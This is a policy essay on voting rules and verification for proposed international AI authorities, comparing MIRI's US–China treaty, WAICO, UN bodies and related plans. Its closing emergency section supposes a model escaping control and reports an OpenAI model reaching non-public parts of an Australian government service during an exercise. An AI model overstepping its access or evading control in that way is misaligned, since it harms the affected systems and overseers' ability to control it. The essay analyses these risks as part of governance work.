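In MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call for stopping everyone from building superintelligence until somebody knows how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. They consider the United States and China indispensable because most frontier AI development takes place there.

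MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a 15-article proposal in which an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide by unanimity. The Council would set budgets, approve challenge inspections and appoint the head of a technical body that tracks chips and checks how operators use them. Either government could veto the technical body's decisions, and amendments would need the Council's consensus. Other countries would take on the same obligations without a seat on the Council. Scher and colleagues expect that some states with leverage over AI development may join later, but they want to keep the Council small so that it can change the rules quickly.

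The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, used about four times that many. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. Governments would move clusters of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored buildings. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the main thresholds for up to 30 days without the Council's approval. This is the agreement's only exception to the two vetoes.

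MIRI's proposal takes its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but changes the voting rule. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it. Under MIRI's proposal, the Council must approve each inspection unanimously. Nothing in the summary bars an accused member from voting, so on that reading the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres. The Council would also judge alleged violations, so on the same reading a finding against either country would need that country's consent.

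MIRI relies on other means to restrain the two governments. Their intelligence agencies would keep watching each other, and permanent inspectors would work inside the monitored sites. Any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could impose trade restrictions, appeal to the Security Council or, as a last resort, launch a limited cyber or military attack on the facility. The Council would review the attack only afterwards, so a veto could not block enforcement or stop one side from starting a war on mistaken evidence. MIRI responds that states already attack what they see as grave threats, and that the agreement would give them alternatives to try first.

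A state could withdraw on 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT. During that year, the Council and the technical body could take steps to ensure that the state did not keep the means to build superintelligence, and the state would have to cooperate. This would close the gap that North Korea used in 1993. But a departing state that still had a Council vote could veto any step that needed the Council's approval.

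Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, AI companies would have no vote or seat. They would have to report their larger training runs in advance, including the code and data, and give the technical body supervised access. Its staff might be limited to reading sensitive material at the company's secure site. The agreement would also forbid some research on algorithms and chips. Scher and colleagues concede that the plan would hurt industry and financial markets, could expose secrets and would give up the American lead in AI.

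An earlier MIRI draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, relied on a more centralised authority. The 2025 version leaves most verification to the two governments, which is closer to how the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's missiles.

### Equal votes on the IAEA and CERN models

Many people have called for "an IAEA for AI", but few have specified how it would vote. *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), by Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in China, goes further than most. Huang proposes a treaty agency that would set binding safety standards for civil AI and check compliance, citing IAEA safeguards as the precedent. Governments would agree a general convention, then add obligations in separate protocols.

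Huang's proposed agency would copy the IAEA's inspections but not its Board. Every state would have an equal vote in the main assembly, so that poorer countries could stop the leading AI powers from dominating. Smaller bodies, such as one that evaluates frontier models, would have their own voting rules. The article gives no thresholds, vetoes or exit rule, and it does not reserve seats for the leading powers.

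AI developers would have a formal role on an advisory council, with the same voice as governments and affected communities. Huang cites the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, as giving governments, employers and workers one vote each, but governments have half the votes at its annual conference, because each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate.

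A "CERN for AI" would do research rather than police states. Its supporters disagree about whether it should build advanced models or only study their safety. In a 2024 essay, Chatham House, a British policy institute, considered the safety-only version and suggested governing it like CERN, with a Council in which each state has one vote and decisions pass by simple majority. It argued that such a Council is hard for any one state or company to capture, and cited the suspension of Russia's observer status at CERN in 2022 as an example of this protection.

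That example supports the argument only in part, because Russia had no vote to lose. If the United States and China both joined an AI laboratory on these terms, they would provide most of its money, and smaller members could outvote them on how to spend it. Chatham House does not propose a list of members or any rules on inspection or exit.

Chatham House is more concerned with companies. A public laboratory that studied frontier models would probably not own any, so it would need privileged access to commercial models and the data behind them. Leading developers have promised some researchers access, but only voluntarily. Companies could therefore limit what the laboratory learned without casting a vote, unless national laws made them cooperate. They also have reason to be careful, since someone could steal their models from a laboratory that held copies.

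### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025, is the only one of these bodies with a signed treaty. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists Russia, Iran, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa among these 37. The United States, India, Japan and all EU members are absent.

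China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first of the founding members, by then 38, to approve it, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

According to Magliveras's (2026) article-by-article analysis, a Council of all members makes decisions under the agreement, and two-thirds of them must attend. The Council must seek consensus, but if every effort fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. If all 38 signatories ratified and voted, 26 votes would pass a decision and 13 would block it. If only the minimum of 26 attended, 18 votes would be enough.

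China has no veto under these rules, and its vote counts the same as Dominica's. Magliveras is more worried about the early months, when the organisation might have only three members. Two would be a quorum, and he warns that one vote could then carry a decision. That is possible only if the other member abstains, because a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both.

Equal voting probably takes little influence from China, as it took little from the Soviet Union in Intersputnik. China proposed WAICO, hosts it and has the AI technology that most other members want. Members will pay dues by contribution class, a system borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, and paying more brings no extra votes. Companies can also donate if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. They can benefit from WAICO because it is meant to match members that need AI services with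 members that supply them.

WAICO deals only with civil uses of AI. Magliveras mentions no power to inspect or limit on training, so it is designed to require very little of its members. A member can leave on a year's notice if it settles its dues. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Slovak institute, Veronika Blablová describes WAICO as mostly a framework for projects that China already runs with individual countries. Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 is more worried and expects it to make Chinese state control of information look like normal international practice.

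The votes that matter most may be those at the United Nations. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected China to use WAICO to build agreement among its members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. WAICO's first 37 signatories hold 19 per cent of the votes in the General Assembly.

### The UN panel and two appeals

The General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy, first met in July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence and publishes reports. Neither body can impose binding rules on states or companies.

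The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General chooses candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, so no government or company can fill the panel with its own people. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first 40 by 117 votes to 2. China and Russia voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States could not block the appointments, though it can disregard the panel's reports.

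*Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) had suggested giving governments more control. A council of 40 states would have approved the experts and the annual report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds, or 27 votes if all 40 took part. The same majority could have changed the report's wording, and dissenting governments could have added footnotes. Experts with direct ties to industry or government could not have sat on the central committee, though each working group could have included up to three people with industry ties. Morse and colleagues hoped governments would take the report more seriously if they had a say over its text. The Assembly created no such council, which protects the findings from political editing but leaves governments with less stake in them.

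On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Existing UN rules would allow two main routes. The General Assembly could adopt a framework by majority, over American or Chinese objections, but it would not be binding. A treaty would bind only the states that ratified it. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to meet the deadline.

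At the launch of WAICO, Guterres said that AI cannot be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The plans from Forethought and MIRI would each put a different handful of countries in charge.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, gives companies a more prominent place than any of the treaty proposals. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Call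 needs no voting rule because it creates no organisation. Each signatory decides for itself what the promises require.

### Allies first or rivals first

Forethought argues for beginning with allies mainly because Washington would refuse a project with China among its founders. It considers American consent the hardest condition to meet, so it also gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes. Nine friendly governments could agree faster than a larger group, and five of them already exchange secrets. The eight allies would have some bargaining power because they could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines that American companies need. Together, the nine might build a long enough lead over everyone else to slow down at dangerous moments, even if only for a few months.

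MIRI replies that such a lead is too short and the danger too great. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The gap may be smaller now. In December 2026 the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), although the leading American companies also have stronger models that they have not released. Scher and colleagues add that even if the United States and China stopped together, another country would catch up in a couple of years, so the two powers would have to bring in the rest of the world. They expect few governments could resist pressure from both.

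MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that urgent common threats have led enemies to join forces before. The United States and the Soviet Union did so against Germany, but their alliance broke down soon after the war. It also began after Germany had attacked the Soviet Union, so Soviet leaders did not need convincing of the danger. American and Chinese leaders do not yet agree that superintelligence threatens them both, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement they propose does not exist.

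Supporters of an allied project can also point to the risk of deadlock. In a two-member Council that requires unanimity, either member can block any decision. Forethought prefers its own plan to a UN project partly because the Security Council is prone to deadlock. The effect of a deadlock depends on which rules stay in force when no decision is made. Under MIRI's agreement, the ban on large training runs would remain, but a deadlocked Council could not tighten the thresholds as algorithms improved, apart from the 30-day emergency changes, so the ban would gradually become less effective.

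An allied project may also provoke the race it is meant to calm. The project Forethought proposes would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and Forethought acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. To reduce that risk, it would offer benefits to non-member countries that keep to the training limits, including a share of the profits, access to the AI and a promise not to use it against their sovereignty.

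That offer would give China very little control. Its portion of the reserved shares would be about 0.9 per cent, nearly all of it because of its population, and Forethought does not make clear whether these shares would carry votes. If China joined and bought all 23 per cent of the shares on sale, it would fall well short of the third it would need to block a major decision. One reader of Forethought's note objected that the plan amounted to a world dictatorship by the five English-speaking allies with 67 per cent of the votes. That figure is the total for all nine founders, but the objection holds for them as a group, because together they could approve any major decision against the wishes of every other country. The Soviet Union turned down a better-protected minority position in Intelsat, where far less was at stake.

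The dispute rests largely on what the authority is for. A project that builds something can succeed without a rival state as a member, as Intelsat did, but a single capable state outside a ban can defeat its purpose. Maggi and Morelli model this second situation, in which unanimity may be the only voting rule that lasts. Forethought's plan puts at least some checks on the United States, so anyone who mainly fears that one country will control superintelligence has reason to prefer it. If the main fear is that superintelligence will escape everyone's control, China needs to be a member from the start.

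Some campaigners are already pursuing the second course. Rufo Guerreschi leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which tries to persuade President Trump's advisers to seek a treaty led by the United States and China. The name is awkward because the Soviet Union rejected the original plan. A reader of Forethought's note objected to the allied project on the ground that Baruch's plan failed because the race it was meant to prevent had already begun, an objection that also applies to a treaty led by the United States and China.

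MIRI does not expect the two governments to accept its whole agreement at once. They would begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and by tracking chips at home. They would then establish direct contact between senior officials and give advance notice of large training runs, later test inspection methods together, and finally accept binding limits. The early steps need no council or votes, so Forethought's allied project could start alongside them. The later steps would conflict with that project, which is meant to train models far above the limit at which MIRI's ban begins.

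## Candidate rules applied to frontier AI

MIRI's agreement would give two governments a veto over nearly everything, and Forethought's draft treaty would apply a single two-thirds rule to every major decision. An AI authority could instead use a different rule for each kind of decision, as ITER does for its total budget and its annual spending. It would make at least five kinds of decision: setting thresholds for the computing that goes into a model or for what the model can do, approving or refusing training runs that exceed them, inspecting data centres, ordering a halt in an emergency, and sharing out benefits such as profits and access to the models.

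The founders of each of these bodies would have to decide who can act and who can block action. Members can argue for a year about how to divide profits, but they would have to decide much faster whether to shut down a model that is attacking computer networks.

### How AI differs from nuclear material

The IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. An AI authority would have to inspect the two countries that lead in the technology, so most serious findings would concern the United States or China. At a summit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust and competition as the main obstacles.

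Some of the private companies that build frontier AI are already discussing limits without any government vote. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each company adopt "common limits" and not cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limits would rest partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing the same data for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He also warned that this loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable.

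AI capabilities also change faster than treaties do. Using OpenAI's figures, Cotra and Denain (2026) of the AI evaluation group METR report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Their colleagues Kinniment, Shetty et al. (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

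The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics, so the IAEA can use the same figure for decades, but the computing needed for a given AI capability falls as algorithms improve. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals to ban training above a fixed number of operations. One sets the limit at 10<sup>24</sup>, one at 10<sup>25</sup> and two at 10<sup>27</sup>. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. A ban on training above 10<sup>27</sup> operations would not have covered any of those models.

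The pseudonymous LessWrong forum user backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user pointed out that Kaplan had said "most" models, so the strongest may have used more.

### What verifiers can check so far

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of checking an agreement into tracking new chips, finding hidden ones and watching what known chips do. Tracking new chips is the most promising of these because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines.

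Finding hidden chips is harder. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Satellite images reliably reveal a data centre with the power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 processors, mainly by its cooling equipment. The cooling equipment of a data centre with 1,000 processors looks like that of a hotel or hospital, and 100 processors fit in a shipping container.

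An authority that sets a lower limit on training compute has to find smaller sites. If an H100 performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, 1,000 H100s would reach MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about a month. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI would allow outside monitored buildings, would take about five years.

The most encouraging experiments have monitored known chips. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one AI chip and recorded its current for 23 hours. He trained a detector only on permitted work, such as answering users' requests, and had it flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. Two other studies from 2026,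 which he summarises, taught detectors to recognise training directly. These detectors were 97 and 98 per cent accurate, but some unfamiliar disguises cut their detection rate to below half.

Kimpson's method has a serious weakness because the operator can spoil the recordings of permitted work from which the detector learns. When he added 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of the recordings that set the alarm level, the detector missed one kind of hidden training completely. It raised no false alarms, so inspectors would not have known it had failed. An agreement would therefore need to guarantee that inspectors are present when operators make these recordings. The experiment also used a single chip, whereas a frontier training run uses many thousands.

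Methods that rely on the chips' own security features are further behind. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the features that could prove what a chip has computed without revealing company secrets do not yet work across many chips at once. Another approach, proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would record a coded fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that the work it declared matches the fingerprints.

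*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines such methods into six layers. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors like Kimpson's. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues judge that states could use the human layers with little preparation, but that cheats could probably get around the technical ones until research advances. Google named 1,254 contributors to its Gemini model, each a potential whistleblower, but such human sources may become scarcer because AI systems may take over much of this work.

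In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) think states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, although rules on AI in weapons would face severe political obstacles. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, say in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available methods vary in maturity and need joint testing. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Amodo has a commercial interest, since it hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment.

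For now, the first evidence of cheating would probably come from a whistleblower or an intelligence agency. A council that had to approve each inspection would probably argue over such evidence, as the test-ban negotiators did, before inspectors saw the site.

### A body of nine members

Suppose an authority has nine members (two leading powers and seven others), each with one vote. If everyone votes yes or no, there are 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, possible patterns of votes. Exactly six members vote yes in 84 of them, seven in 36, eight in nine and all nine in one. If a proposal needs at least six yes votes, it therefore passes in 130 of the 512 patterns.

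If the six votes must include both powers, at least four of the other seven members must join them, which happens in 35 + 21 + 7 + 1 = 64 voting patterns. If the six must include at least one power, the rule excludes only the eight patterns in which six or seven of the other members vote yes and both powers vote no, leaving 122. Under a red-light rule that requires seven votes to stop an inspection, the inspection is stopped in 46 patterns and goes ahead in 466.

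| Rule | Patterns out of 512 | Share | Share if each member is 80% likely to be in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (5 of 9) | 256 | 50.0% | 98% |
| 6 of 9 | 130 | 25.4% | 91% |
| 6 of 9, including at least one power | 122 | 23.8% | 89% |
| 6 of 9, including both powers | 64 | 12.5% | 62% |
| Inspection goes ahead unless 7 of 9 stop it | 466 | 91.0% | Over 99.9% |

Under the red-light rule, inspections can go ahead even when they are unpopular. If each member had an 80 per cent chance of voting to stop an inspection, it would still go ahead 26 per cent of the time.

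Giving both powers a veto also shifts influence away from the other seven members. Under the plain rule of six, each member has 11.1 per cent of the voting power on the Banzhaf index. With the two vetoes, each power has 23.9 per cent and each of the others has 7.5 per cent. Requiring the support of at least one power, rather than both, changes the plain rule's balance only slightly, giving each power 13.4 per cent and each of the others 10.5 per cent.

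These figures treat votes as independent. The shares in the third column also assume that each government is as likely to vote yes as no.

### When members vote in blocs

Suppose one power has four allies, the other has three, and allies always vote together. Under a simple majority, the bloc of five wins whenever the two blocs disagree. A power that expects to lead the smaller bloc, as China probably would, has little reason to join.

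Under the rule of six, the larger bloc needs one vote from the other side to pass a proposal, and the smaller bloc needs two. If every member votes with its bloc, only proposals that both blocs support can pass, so each bloc has a veto although no single member does. A formal veto for each bloc's leader matters only when allies defect. The larger bloc's leader would still be protected if one ally changed sides, but not if two did. The smaller bloc's leader would lose its protection if just one of its three allies changed sides, so it has more to gain from a written veto.

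Neutral members would reduce that protection further. If one power had three allies, the other had two, and two members were neutral, the larger bloc could pass anything by winning over both neutrals, which would give it six votes. The smaller bloc would have only five votes with both neutrals.

Under the red-light rule, stopping an inspection takes seven votes, so neither bloc could do it alone. The larger bloc would need two votes from the other side and the smaller one three. Under a green-light rule of six, even the larger bloc would need a defector to start an inspection of its rival. The red-light rule exposes both powers equally, which makes it easier to present as fair, but it depends on the blocs staying roughly this size. A bloc of seven could stop every inspection of its leader and pass anything that needed six votes. Admitting new members should therefore require both powers'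 consent.

### A rule for each decision

The table illustrates one way to match rules to decisions in the nine-member body. The best numbers would depend on who the members were.

| Decision | Who can act | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Lower a threshold | Nobody needs to, because it falls on an agreed schedule | Six members, including both powers |
| Raise a threshold | Six members, including both powers | Either power, or any four members |
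| Approve a training run above the threshold | Six members, including both powers | Either power, or any four members |
| Inspect a data centre | Any member | Seven members |
| Order an emergency halt | Any three members, for 30 days | Nobody at first; any four members can prevent an extension |
| Share out benefits | Six members, including at least one power | Both powers together, or any four members |

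Thresholds need to fall by default. If the computing needed for a dangerous capability halved every year, a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would have to fall to 10<sup>23</sup> in a little over three years to give the same protection. An automatic schedule would work like Intelsat's annual recalculation of shares, which happens without a vote. If members voted independently, a cut would take effect in 448 of the 512 possible voting patterns. A schedule that proved too strict would hurt both powers, giving them a common reason to postpone it. But one power could not stop the schedule alone, so this is probably the rule most likely to make a power leave.

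The safer default for training runs is refusal. Two hostile powers would reject each other's applications, or perhaps trade approvals one for one. Refusal by default suits an authority whose purpose is to prevent dangerous training, but it would cripple a joint project like Forethought's. Governments would also be voting on companies' products and could learn a rival's secrets. The authority's staff could handle the technical details and give governments only a summary.

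Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest capping the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and independent auditors would check the figures. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by about a year, which they think is probably not enough. An authority could vote once on the cap instead of judging every application, but the cap would not stop a particularly dangerous run that fitted within it.

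A red-light rule for inspections leaves members free to harass one another with requests, which an annual quota like the one in New START would limit. The seven other members could supply inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that states may trust a third party more than a rival not to steal secrets, though third parties take longer to organise and lack the major powers' intelligence capabilities. They suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

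When the body votes on benefits, members who provide little could vote themselves a share of what the powers provide. The requirement for at least one power's support prevents this without letting either power block a deal alone. One power's bloc, joined by one defector, could still make the other power contribute, so any new contribution should need the contributor's consent.

### A state that can build frontier AI alone

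No voting rule can stop the United States or China from ignoring a vote it dislikes. Russia's refusal to leave the Zaporizhzhia power station shows how little a majority on the IAEA Board can do against a great power.

Neither the United States nor China can secure the other's restraint by acting alone. The United States can train a model without China's permission, but it cannot inspect a Chinese data centre without an agreement. If either country defied the authority, it would risk losing its inspectors' access to the other and releasing the other from its limits. This deters defiance only if each government values the other's restraint more than its own freedom to race ahead, and a government confident of winning might not.

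Chip suppliers also have some leverage, and a body that included their governments could punish defiant states by cutting off supplies, though China would be very unlikely to accept Taiwan as a member. The leverage would grow only slowly, because a defiant state would keep the chips it already had. On the assumptions used above, 10,000 H100s could reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in three days. The threat of a cutoff is therefore better at preventing a long race than at stopping one forbidden training run.

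### A veto during an emergency

The second objection concerns speed. If a dangerous model escaped control in one power's data centre, that government might deny the problem or hope to contain it quietly, and could use its veto to block a halt.

An authority can avoid this by not letting a veto block the start of a halt, much as snapback prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions on Iran. In the body of nine, any three members could order a halt, so either bloc could order one without the other. If members voted independently, 466 of the 512 possible voting patterns would produce a halt. The halt would end after 30 days unless six members voted to extend it, so a longer one would need support from both blocs.

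Letting only three members order a halt invites abuse, because a power that was falling behind could use one to catch up. To discourage this, a halt could apply to every member's large training runs, including those of the countries that ordered it. Those three members could also lose the right to order another halt for a year unless six members agreed. Even so, a halt would hurt the leader more than its rival, and the leader would probably resist this rule more than any other in the table.

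A legal order to shut down a data centre also has to be carried out, and a major power could refuse to recognise it, as Russia and China did with the restored sanctions. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if every chip were in a monitored facility, someone could cut the power to all of a facility's chips from a single point, but the host government would control the building. Baker and colleagues advise requiring several parties to approve any enforcement that acts through the chips themselves, to prevent abuse. Requiring more approvals would make a shutdown slower.

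Members would also have to agree in advance on what counts as an emergency. The United States and China have not publicly done so even for their incident channel. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), their statements do not specify who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what should follow an alert. In a borderline case mentioned in the same article, OpenAI said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patients' records. Under the rule of three, Australia and two other members could have halted frontier training worldwide over that incident, unless the treaty defined an emergency narrowly enough to exclude it.
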